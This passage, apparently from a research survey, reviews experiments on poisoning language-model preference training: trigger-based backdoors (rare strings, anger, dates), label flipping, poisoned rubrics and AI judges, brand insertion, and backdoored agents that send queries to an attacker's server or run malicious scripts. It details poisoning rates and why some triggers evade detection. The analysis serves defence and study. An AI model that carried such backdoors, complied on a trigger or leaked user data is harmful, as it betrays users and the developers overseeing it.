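| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B, 32B | 8.0, 54.0 | 16.3, 33.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B, 9B | 10.6, 8.9 | 20.1, 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2.3, 0.7 | 24.1, 26.9 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 9.7, 15.0 | 13.1, 17.3 |

Model size has no consistent effect on attacks that insert names. When the attack lowers quality, the larger model in every family loses more points, partly because it starts with a higher score. With the trigger, the helpfulness score of Qwen-2.5 fell from 46 to about 10 for the 0.5B version and from 65 to about 12 for the 14B version.

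The attack reduced helpfulness by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 48, but truthfulness by at most 20 and honesty by at most 12. So an attacker who flips labels could probably make a model useless on command, but might have only a modest effect when trying to make it lie on command.

Changing the training formula made little difference. Fu and colleagues tested DPO and four related methods on Llama-2-7b, and average attack success ranged from 22.7 to 30.0 points. Ordinary DPO had the highest score, and a variant designed for noisy labels was only slightly lower at 28.6.

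### How success grows with the poisoning rate

To see how the poisoning rate matters, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% on three models and fitted a line to the logarithm of the frequency. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, with the poisoning rate r written as a fraction, they got

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Under this formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The model would mention Tesla in 0.06% of triggered answers with no poison, 0.25% with 1% poison, 4.5% with 3%, and 79% with 5%.

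The formula predicts that a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 160 comparisons, would add about one mention of Tesla in 8,552 answers. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behavior. As the poisoning rate rises, the predicted effect stays negligible over a wide range and then grows very quickly, so a developer who tests a small amount of poison could become overconfident about a slightly larger amount.

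The fit is also rough. For Llama-3-8b and Trump, the formula predicts a frequency of 189% at a 3% poisoning rate, which is impossible. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, it predicts about 6.5%, while the main experiment measured 65%. The log-linear relation describes how the effect starts to grow but can't reliably predict how much poisoned data a given attack needs.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

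A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt. The year was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3% of comparisons and 2022 or 2023 in the honest ones. They then tested years that had appeared in neither group. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was 63 for 2020 and 2021, the same as for the honest years. For 2026 and 2027 it fell to 28 and 32, close to the score of 27 for the poisoned years.

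The model had apparently learned a rule like "after 2023" instead of memorizing two strings. Version numbers worked similarly, though the effect on Llama-3-8b was weaker. If a chatbot's prompts include the date, a backdoor like this could pass every test before a certain date and then switch on for all users. To plant it this way, an attacker would also need to control the honest prompts, unless the developer already puts the year in them.

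Fu and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once people are using it. A simple rule about numbers explains the results, and nothing in the experiment shows that the models recognized whether they were in training.

Rewording an ordinary trigger weakened it much more. In the attack on helpfulness, the trigger "What do you think?" lowered Llama-3-8b's score by 48 points, while the paraphrases "What are your thoughts?" and "How do you see it?" lowered it by 19 and 2. A developer who tests a phrase close to the trigger might therefore detect the backdoor, but could easily miss it by choosing the wrong paraphrase.

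### Preferring an answer and writing it

Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that a model can learn the attacker's preference almost perfectly and still seldom act on it. Their paper is mainly about poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, where their attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time, but an appendix tests DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI. The favored answer took a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for, and the other gave similar information without that view.

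| Measure | Pythia-2.8B before | Pythia-2.8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the attacker's answer is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts that get a negative answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains a relative preference. The DPO loss depends only on how the favored answer's probability changes compared with the other's, and any particular long answer is extremely improbable. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10^40 chance of writing the neutral answer word for word and a 1 in 10^42 chance of writing the negative one. If training makes the neutral answer 10,000 times less likely and leaves the negative one alone, the negative answer becomes 100 times as likely as the neutral one. The model now ranks the two answers as the attacker wanted, but it will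 still almost never write either. Whether the answers it does write are negative depends on how far the training generalizes beyond those two.

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the neutral one's probability falls faster. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't allow this, because its loss falls only when the target answer becomes more likely. PPO avoids the problem by training on answers the model has written. DPO therefore removes one obstacle for the attacker but adds another, since training on the poisoned labels may not make the attacker's preferred answer more likely.

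This may not be the whole explanation, because the first row of the table covers pairs from the training data and the second covers new prompts. Some of the gap could therefore be an ordinary failure to generalize. Measuring the preference on new pairs would separate the two explanations. The experiment also consists of one run for each of two models. Still, it shows that comparing the probabilities of two given answers can greatly overstate how dangerous a poisoned model is in use, much as the reward model's accuracy did in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

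PoisonBench's best results show that DPO can sometimes almost completely change what a model writes. The benchmark's attack inserted a specific name after a fixed phrase, a behavior that is probably easier to generalize than a negative attitude toward a broad subject.

### Anger as a trigger

*GREAT* also uses a broad trigger, anger in a violent request, but with more success. GPT-4.1 wrote about 4,700 angry remarks in many styles and on many subjects, and the attack uses a varied, representative selection of them in its poisoned prompts so that the model learns to respond to anger in general. The attack poisons the fine-tuning data as well as the DPO data.

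With 1% poison and 100 different angry remarks, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry remarks it had never seen. With 10% poison and 2,000 remarks, it did so for 86%. These figures overstate the effect of the backdoor, because a model poisoned at the 1% rate with only the trigger "SUDO" gave harmful answers to 48% of such requests. The angry examples seem to account for about 24 of the 72 percentage points. The models were also not very safe to begin with, and gave harmful answers to about 24% of normal test prompts.

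The backdoor could also activate during a conversation. When a simulated user replied angrily to a model's refusal of a violent request, the model gave a harmful answer within three attempts 75% of the time.

A search for odd strings would probably miss this attack. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Adding "SUDO" to a prompt raised its perplexity by 59%, while adding the angry remarks raised it by 2.7%. Counting repeated phrases wouldn't help much either, since each remark appeared only two to four times. Counting would work better against PoisonBench, where about one training prompt in 33 ends with the same sentence. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context defeat traditional detection methods.

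Searching for odd strings is still worthwhile, because it is easy and some of the most effective triggers in PoisonBench were strange ones. An attacker who has to avoid them can use a common phrase, which may work poorly, or a natural pattern such as anger, which is hard to keep secret. A safety tester who sends a chatbot angry, violent requests could discover a backdoor triggered by anger without looking at the training data.

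## Experiments with several poisoned stages or automatic rewards

A labeling vendor may supply the same developer with both preference comparisons and demonstrations, which are example answers for supervised fine-tuning. An attacker inside that vendor can poison both kinds of data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026) measures how much poisoning both helps the attacker, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

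The fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests answered with refusals. The preference comparisons came from the harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr had used. To poison a demonstration, the researchers added "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. To poison a comparison, they added the same sentence to the prompt and flipped the label.

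### Two weak attacks that share a trigger

Poisoned demonstrations planted a strong backdoor, but later preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, suppressed it, leaving attack success close to zero in all four models. The table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B when the attacker poisoned the demonstrations, the DPO comparisons or both. The counts are approximate.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success after DPO |
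|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 100% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 60.8% |

Poisoning DPO alone reached 100% only at a 2% poisoning rate. Adding about 22 poisoned demonstrations halved the number of poisoned comparisons the attacker needed. The paper describes this as splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% across two stages, which reached 100%, compared with 92.8% when the whole budget went to DPO.

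But the two percentages have different denominators, so adding them makes little sense. The split attack used about 450 records and the DPO-only attack about 640, which makes splitting look even better than the paper suggests. The attack in the last row of the table used only about 300 records, though the paper calls its budget larger than the split attack's. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of 250 test prompts, so the exact ranking is less certain than the general finding that a few bad demonstrations reduce the number of flips an attacker needs.

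The researchers counted a reply as a success if it agreed to the request. One of their examples says only "I'm here to help with that request". A score of 100% therefore means the model stopped refusing, but some of its answers may have been useless to an attacker.

With PPO, neither attack worked alone, even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned, but the two together planted a working backdoor in the larger models. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 5% of the comparisons and about 22 demonstrations was enough to make the answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful, according to a clean reward model.

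This fits the earlier explanation of why PPO is hard to poison. A chatbot that has just been trained on thousands of refusals writes very few harmful answers, so the reward model has little to reinforce. The poisoned demonstrations teach the chatbot to write the first ones.

The combined PPO attack did not work on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The paper suggests that the attack works only on models with enough capacity, but one small model is weak evidence for a threshold. One of the paper's captions attributes the successful PPO results to this model, probably by mistake. Separate results for Llama-3 8B show the same pattern of two attacks that work only together.

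Two attackers who don't coordinate seem to gain much less. The researchers gave each stage its own trigger on Llama-3 8B, with 1% of the demonstrations and 1% of the DPO comparisons poisoned. Answers to harmful prompts without a trigger scored 1.14 on average. The DPO trigger lowered this to −5.23, while the fine-tuning trigger lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers in one prompt had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% poisoned comparisons, neither trigger had much effect.

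### Whether the first backdoor is dormant or gone

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* concludes that preference training deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning but doesn't remove it. It bases this on the attack's success rate, which is near zero after clean preference training but rises sharply when the preference data is poisoned too.

The two-stage experiments don't quite test this, because poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training instead of following it. They show that a poisoned second stage can preserve a backdoor that a clean second stage would have suppressed, but they don't show whether any of the backdoor remains after the clean stage.

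The paper's three-stage runs give better evidence on this question, and they suggest the opposite answer. Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO. Clean DPO weakened the backdoor from poisoned demonstrations so much that poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons mostly failed to bring it back. The backdoor did last into PPO when the attacker poisoned DPO instead of the demonstrations.

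Some trace of the backdoor could still remain. A better test would take two models after clean preference training, only one of which had earlier been trained on poisoned demonstrations, and train both on the same few triggered examples. If the previously poisoned model learned the backdoor faster, that would justify the word "deactivated".

### The conflict with the 5% figure

Rando and Tramèr planted their backdoor by poisoning 5% of the comparisons. They say, without giving figures, that clean fine-tuning data would not have prevented the backdoor, but it did in the 2026 experiments. *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026) gives the newer result some support, because RLHF produced the weakest backdoors of the three training methods it compared. However, it used at most 200 poisoned examples, about as many as Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, which also failed to affect the chatbot.

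Both claims could be true, because the models started PPO in different states. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Bai and colleagues' data, some of which are harmful. A model trained on them probably complies with a harmful request occasionally, even without poison, which gives a corrupted reward model compliant answers to reinforce. The 2026 models had learned from explicit refusals. The triggers also differed. "SUDO" is an unusual word, while the later trigger is an ordinary sentence, and PoisonBench found that ordinary phrases often make weaker triggers.

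To settle the matter, researchers could fine-tune four versions of the same base model, two on the preferred answers and two on explicit refusals, and poison the training data for one of each pair. They would then train reward models with 0%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the comparisons poisoned, and run PPO on all 16 combinations with the same trigger and several random seeds. Every reward model should start from a clean model. Rando and Tramèr built theirs on the poisoned fine-tuned models, which may have made the trigger easier to learn. Measuring how often each fine-tuned version complies with a triggered request before PPO would also help.

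If 5% poisoning worked on the clean version trained on preferred answers but failed on the clean version trained on refusals, Rando and Tramèr's footnote would be right and the starting model would explain the conflict. If it failed on both, the 5% figure would apply only to an attacker who can also poison the demonstrations.

### Buying both kinds of data from one vendor

Someone with write access to a vendor's demonstrations and comparisons can put the same trigger in both. Poisoning the demonstrations adds little work for the attacker and leaves little more for a reviewer to find, since the smallest successful attack used 22 poisoned demonstrations, less than 0.1% of the fine-tuning data.

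A developer who checks each dataset by training on it with everything else clean would get misleading results here. Clean comparisons suppress the effect of poisoned demonstrations, and under PPO clean demonstrations hide the effect of poisoned comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls this the "single-attacker illusion". The developer has to test a model trained on all the purchased data together, and even that test will find the backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

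Buying demonstrations and comparisons from separate vendors would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need access to both. It wouldn't stop an intruder in the developer's own storage, or one person who works for both vendors. The three-stage results suggest that running DPO on comparisons from a trusted source before PPO would also help.

### When clean later training fails to remove a backdoor

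Clean training can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), poisoned demonstrations taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send the user's question to a server the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with clean data and rewards, and the rate rose to 40–98% on the training prompts and 13–30% on new ones.

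The attacker's server returned correct answers, so a model that used it earned more reward than one that didn't. Qwen3-8B's rate of using the server stayed at exactly zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A developer who checked the model before reinforcement learning, or early in it, would not have seen it use the server.

The server could also change the model's later answers. The server added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its responses, and Qwen3-8B learned to copy it. By step 380, the model named that brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about which printer to buy, up from 7%, without needing to contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement.

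This attack requires a training environment with internet access, and it failed on a Qwen3-8B checkpoint trained with less poison. It also begins with demonstrations, so it doesn't show that someone who can only flip labels could do the same.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned an even earlier stage, the web text from which a model first learns language. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behavior was to download and run the attacker's script in response to a trigger, either any file path containing the word "anthropic" or a rare string of symbols. All later training was clean. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

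| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every attempt succeeded 8% of the time, at least one of 32 would succeed about 93% of the time. But the best-of-32 figure may be more relevant for an attacker who needs only one success on a busy system. The same attack with the file path reached only 13.1% on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the backdoor grew stronger with model size over the range Hu and colleagues tested.

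The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, far more than an annotator could write. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20% for a single model trained on the full amount.

These studies planted different behaviors, so their differing results on whether clean training removes backdoors don't necessarily conflict. Training a model to prefer harmless answers directly opposes a jailbreak backdoor. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage also used harmlessness comparisons, but those are conversations and teach the model little about which commands to run. In the server experiment, later training rewarded the planted behavior. A developer therefore can't expect later training to remove a backdoor unless that training penalizes the planted behavior.

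None of these studies plants a backdoor through preference labels alone and then applies only clean training. The run in which a DPO backdoor lasted into PPO comes closest, but that run's reward model was also poisoned.

### Rewards from a program

When a program scores the answers, for instance against an answer key, a dishonest annotator has no labels to flip. Developers often use such scores in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

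The attacker can still poison the problems. *Backdoors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) combined ordinary math, science and coding problems with harmful requests. The prompts were written so that a model that refused the harmful part would stop before solving the problem and earn no reward, while one that complied and then solved the problem earned the full reward. The checking program worked correctly, but it rewarded compliance because it checked only the final answer.

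About 200 such prompts, roughly 2% of the data, were enough for the attack to work. After training on math problems, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 76% of triggered test prompts, compared with 11% for the same model trained without the poison. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 67% and 16%. Neither model's safety score on prompts without the trigger changed much. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more in this case than their share of the data, since the attack worked about as well in datasets of different sizes as long as that number stayed the same.

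The trigger is a long set of instructions, which a reviewer could find more easily than a single secret word. It is also a mild jailbreak even without poisoning. On one benchmark it raised the compliance of the unpoisoned Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18%, and poisoning raised it further to 59%. The experiment still shows that a vendor who writes problems for automatic grading can harm a model without supplying any labels. The attack left the answer keys correct, but someone who could falsify them could also cause wrong answers to be rewarded, much as flipped labels do.

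### Labels from an AI judge

For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly have another language model compare the answers. A change to that model can affect every label it produces, whereas a human annotator can falsify only their own items.

The easiest part to change may be the rubric, the written instructions for judging which answer is better. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied an attacker who can edit the rubric but not the judge or the answers. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rubric using examples of the judge's supposed mistakes. Some were real mistakes on a benchmark used for quality checks, and others were correct judgments on the type of question under attack, which the researchers had marked as wrong. The resulting rubrics looked like ordinary improvements and passed the benchmark check, but lowered the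 judge's accuracy on the attacked questions by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness.

Ding and colleagues then used the judge's labels for DPO, and the trained models acquired the same bias. Using several judges or checking against more benchmarks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This attack requires less access than most label-flipping attacks, because editing one document has the same effect as flipping thousands of labels. Outsiders have sometimes been able to edit such documents, as with Scale AI's publicly editable project files, described earlier.

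Another route is to poison the judge's own training data. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a trigger in some of the answers used to train a judge and gave those answers the highest grade. Poisoning one percent of the data was enough to triple the score of a chatbot that included the trigger in its answers. In one of their settings, the attacker is an annotator who can write the text and the grades but can't choose which examples the developer uses. So if a judge is trained on people's labels, a dishonest annotator can still influence the labels it later produces.

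Tong and colleagues tested judges that grade finished chatbots, but did not train a new model on a poisoned judge's labels. If a developer trained a model on such labels, anyone who could insert the trigger into an answer could make that answer win its comparison. How much this would damage the new model is unknown.

A biased judge may even pass on a preference through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write lists of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, served as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers took five lists and calculated how much more probable the instruction made each one. They labeled the list with the largest increase as the better answer and the one with the smallest as the worse.

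When the judge loved cats, the first model's preference for cats after DPO on these labels was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. Reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The result was similar for lions and weakest for pandas. A reviewer reading the comparisons would see only lists of numbers, with no sensible reason to prefer either one.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with GRPO, where a judge scored each list of numbers or invented words. In 17 of 48 experimental settings, the judge's favorite animal measurably influenced the model trained on its scores. The effects were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the animals named in the models' answers changed in only two settings. When the judge favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the matching trait had changed measurably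 in the trained model in six of 12 settings by the end of training, but two of those six changes were in the opposite direction.

Editing the rubric has a larger effect, so an attacker who controls a judge has little reason to use such a weak method. The hidden effect also seems to depend on how closely the judge and the trained model are related. Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of the same model, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single setting where the judge was larger or came from a different model family. Their models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so this is only modest evidence that a developer could avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated judge.

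## Experiments that shift content or values without a trigger

Without a secret trigger to separate poisoned comparisons from honest ones, an attacker who wants to change what a model tells everyone must, in theory, flip many more labels. But honest labels counteract the attack only when they bear on the behavior the attacker wants to change. For example, thousands of honest comparisons teach a chatbot to avoid hate speech, but hardly any affect how often it mentions Coca-Cola.

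The harm also depends on what the attack changes. Some attacks change style or wording, for example by making answers longer or adding brand names. Attacks that change the model's values affect what it endorses, recommends or refuses across many subjects.

### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, made a chatbot give longer answers by flipping labels alone. Longer answers can cost users money, because many AI services charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of about 330,000 harmlessness comparisons and used it to train a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B with PPO. Their method, RankPoison, flips the labels of comparisons in which the preferred answer was much shorter than the other but about equally safe. The table compares RankPoison with flipping a random 5% from the comparisons in which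 the shorter answer had won.

| Measure | Honest labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the honest model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Test pairs where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |

In the last row, a small change in the reward model was enough to make the chatbot's answers 36% longer. The reward model lost a mild preference for short answers but never came to prefer long ones.

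The poisoning changed the model's style. When a user asked how to make a bomb at home, the unpoisoned model refused in 46 tokens and the poisoned model refused in 127. The same method also made a model use more exclamation marks, and their measured frequency in its answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

As a side effect, the attack raised the share of harmful answers by about a third. When the researchers stopped checking that the two answers in each pair were about equally safe, the average length reached 116 tokens and 16.7% of the answers were harmful. An attacker who wants only longer answers therefore has to choose carefully which labels to flip. RankPoison does this by searching the entire dataset, which a single annotator never sees.

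The paper appeared at ACL in 2024. Like the other experiments from that time, it used models that are now several generations old, so it is better evidence that such an attack can work than of how many labels the attack would require today.

### Praise for a company in every answer

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, in a chosen tone, in response to any prompt. The targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. In PoisonBench, by contrast, Fu and colleagues inserted names only after a trigger phrase.

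The attacker in this study adds comparisons instead of flipping labels. Google's PaLM 2 model rewrote good answers so that they praised or criticized the target. Most of the new comparisons favored a rewritten answer over one that people had rejected. The rest trained the reward model on tone, for example by favoring praise of Shell over criticism of it.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to 349,000 drawn from votes on Reddit, a rate of 1%, and 2,000 to the 44,000 in Anthropic's public helpfulness data, a rate of 4.6%. They also put the rewritten answers in the fine-tuning data. They trained the chatbot, FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), with best-of-N instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the chatbot generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-scoring one.

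An attack counted as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of test prompts. Eighteen of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset succeeded. With a positive tone, the wanted mentions appeared on at least 95% of prompts for all six targets on the helpfulness data and for four of the six on the Reddit data. These figures cover only the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest, so a user who received a single random answer would probably see somewhat fewer mentions.

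A poisoning rate of 1% could have such a large effect because honest annotators had almost never compared an answer that mentions Shell with a similar one that doesn't, which left few honest labels to counteract the poisoned ones. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% on both datasets, so a routine test would not have detected the poisoning.

Criticism was harder to plant than praise, and five of the negative attacks produced the intended mentions on 3% of prompts or fewer. On the helpfulness data, honest labels may have counteracted the attack, because a reward model trained on clean data preferred a positive mention to a negative one about 65% of the time. This can't fully explain the difference, because negative attacks were also weaker on the Reddit data, where the clean reward model had no clear preference.

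The most successful attacks would have been easy for users to notice, because the chatbot praised Coca-Cola in almost every answer, including answers about unrelated subjects. Baumgärtner and colleagues call this "over-aggressive" and suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to certain prompts.

The added sentences express an opinion, so the result is more than a change in wording. But a model can learn to add a kind sentence about refugees without judging refugee policy any differently, and counting mentions doesn't show whether its judgments changed.

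Poisoning the fine-tuning data may also have been essential. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate from the pattern of successes and failures that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the chatbot already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. Rando and Tramèr's attack had the same problem with PPO.

### Raising or lowering one chosen answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower goal in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Their attacker flips labels so that a reward model scores one chosen item above the alternatives (promotion) or below them (demotion). For example, a company might want to promote its own product, or someone might want to demote a chatbot's accurate answer about vaccines.

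With safety comparisons and a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels produced a success rate of about 100% in both directions. In a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, that would be about 1,000 flips. So few were enough partly because the data contains duplicate answers, which let the attacker flip comparisons that include a copy of the target. The attack also worked on a chatbot trained against the poisoned reward model, with success rates of 93% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 99% at 5%, though these come from a single training run.

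Attacks on other kinds of data needed more flips. For Amazon product recommendations, flipping 1% of the labels gave a success rate of 60–70%, and flipping 5% gave 100%. In Atari video games, where the reward model judges images, even flipping 5% of the labels gave a success rate of at most about 50%. The reward models' accuracy on other comparisons usually fell only slightly.

One of their findings makes it less reassuring that real attackers know less than the attackers in theoretical work. A simple method that flips the comparisons most similar to the target often did as well as one that calculates how each flip would affect training, and sometimes did much better. The simple method can work without any knowledge of the developer's model. Attacks on the games and on simulated robots also weakened only slowly as the share of the dataset that the attacker could see and change got smaller.

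A success rate of 100% applies only to the chosen target. Making a reward model overrate one answer about vaccines changes content, but it need not affect how the model scores other medical answers.

### A platform that flips labels on one subject

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) is the closest experimental model of a dishonest vendor. The attacker controls the software that a developer uses for RLHF. The developer uploads preference comparisons to make a chatbot less hateful. The platform uses a classifier to find those containing hate speech and flips some of their labels before training the reward model. It leaves all other comparisons alone, and developers working on other subjects get untampered results.

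A vendor could do the same thing before delivering the data. An attacker who can pick out the examples on a subject can flip every label on them, leaving no honest labels on that subject to counteract the flipped ones.

Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, about 1,550 of which contained hate speech. They flipped 25% to 100% of the labels on the hate speech comparisons, or 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on ordinary test comparisons.

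| Share of hate-speech labels flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

With GPT-2, flipping every label on the subject lowered overall accuracy by only about three points. A developer might attribute the drop to disagreement among annotators.

The evidence about what the poisoned reward models learned is weaker. Entezami and Naseh observe that these models scored a set of texts related to hate speech higher than the clean models did, and they infer that the poisoned models encourage hate speech. But only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so a generally higher level of scores is weak evidence for that inference.

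They then used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters. The same clean reward model scored all the finished models' answers, so this comparison is fair. Answers from the attacked models tended to score lower, even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the hate-speech labels. The pattern varied between models, and the largest one's answers seemed to get worse in general, with scores close to zero.

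This experiment comes closer to testing a change in values than one about length or brand names, because the attacker tries to remove a moral restraint. But a lower score can mean either hateful text or merely poor text, and the clean reward model was right only about two thirds of the time. Reading the answers, or having people rate them, would have settled whether they were hateful or just poor. Entezami and Naseh recommend a large human evaluation.

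### False facts from one user's votes

In the attack by Hilel and colleagues, described earlier, an ordinary chatbot user upvotes false statements that the model produces at random on request. The experiments used the chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta and the training method Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from up and down votes on single answers rather than pairs.

Two hundred of the attacker's votes in a training set of 2,000 taught the model about an invented animal called a wag. In multiple-choice questions, the poisoned model gave the attacker's statement a higher probability than a normal answer 51% of the time, up from 5%. When the attacker also added an ordinary question such as "What is Wag?" to the prompt, the figure was 65%. It was 97% for an attacker who could write answers directly into the training data, instead of having to get the model to generate them as a user must.

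False financial news was a harder test because it concerned real institutions such as Apple and the Federal Reserve. With 2,000 ordinary votes in the training set, 1,000 attacker votes raised the rate at which the model favored the false headline from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, 1,000 attacker votes raised it from 32% to 73%. Between 250 and 1,000 attacker votes generally produced rates of 75–87%. The experiment used 240 training runs for each combination of vote counts, far more than most poisoning experiments use.

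The attacker's share of the votes fell from 33% to 9% between those two cases, but the success rate fell by only 12 points. This suggests that the number of false votes matters more than their share, as long as the honest votes concern something else. The honest votes here came from a general dataset, and none contradicted the false headlines. A subject on which thousands of users vote honestly might be much harder to poison.

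All these results depend on assumptions about how feedback enters training:

- The provider trains directly on users' votes and keeps the prompts that came with them.
- It doesn't filter out odd prompts or limit how many votes one user can contribute.
- The ordinary votes resemble UltraFeedback, a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, so they probably changed the model very little.

Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter feedback in ways that stop the attack. Hundreds of requests from one account to flip a coin between the same two statements would be easy to find. In the version of the paper listed for ICLR 2026, they add that the attack also works with DPO, so it doesn't depend on KTO.

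The test also measures which of two given statements the model assigns a higher probability, not what it writes when asked about Apple. In the experiments with negative answers about AI, described earlier, a model could almost always rank the attacker's answer first and still seldom write anything like it. Hilel and colleagues changed the model's apparent knowledge, not its values. In another test, they made it favor code that skips a security check on internet connections, with a success rate of 53%, but this took 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000.

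### Steering with honest judgments

A vendor can also influence a model without any false labels by choosing who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have time to judge one of two chatbot answers, one about health and the other about politics. Past judgments suggest that Alice is the more likely of the two to call a health answer unsafe, and that Bob is the more likely to call a political answer unsafe.

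At first, Alice judges the political answer and Bob judges the health answer. If the vendor swaps their assignments, both answers become more likely to be labeled "unsafe". Both people still label honestly, and each still judges one answer, so a check that counts how much each person contributed would find no difference.

The vendor needs to know which subjects Alice is strict about, and it can find this in her past labels. Knowing that she is strict in general doesn't help if everyone's workload is fixed, because her general strictness affects the same number of labels whichever items the vendor gives her.

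Liu and colleagues tested this on DICES, a public dataset in which many people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. An algorithm predicted each person's judgments from their earlier ones and assigned people to conversations to maximize the number of "unsafe" judgments. It kept everyone's workload, the number of judges per conversation and the demographic mix the same. They then trained the language model Qwen3.5-2B on the real judgments of the people the algorithm had chosen.

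The table compares the result with the average of six assignments that ignored past judgments. The last column gives the fewest labels someone would have had to falsify, starting from either of two such assignments, to get the same counts of "unsafe" judgments.

| Design | Judgments used | Change in share flagged unsafe, in points | 95% interval | Equivalent false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 | 94–95 |
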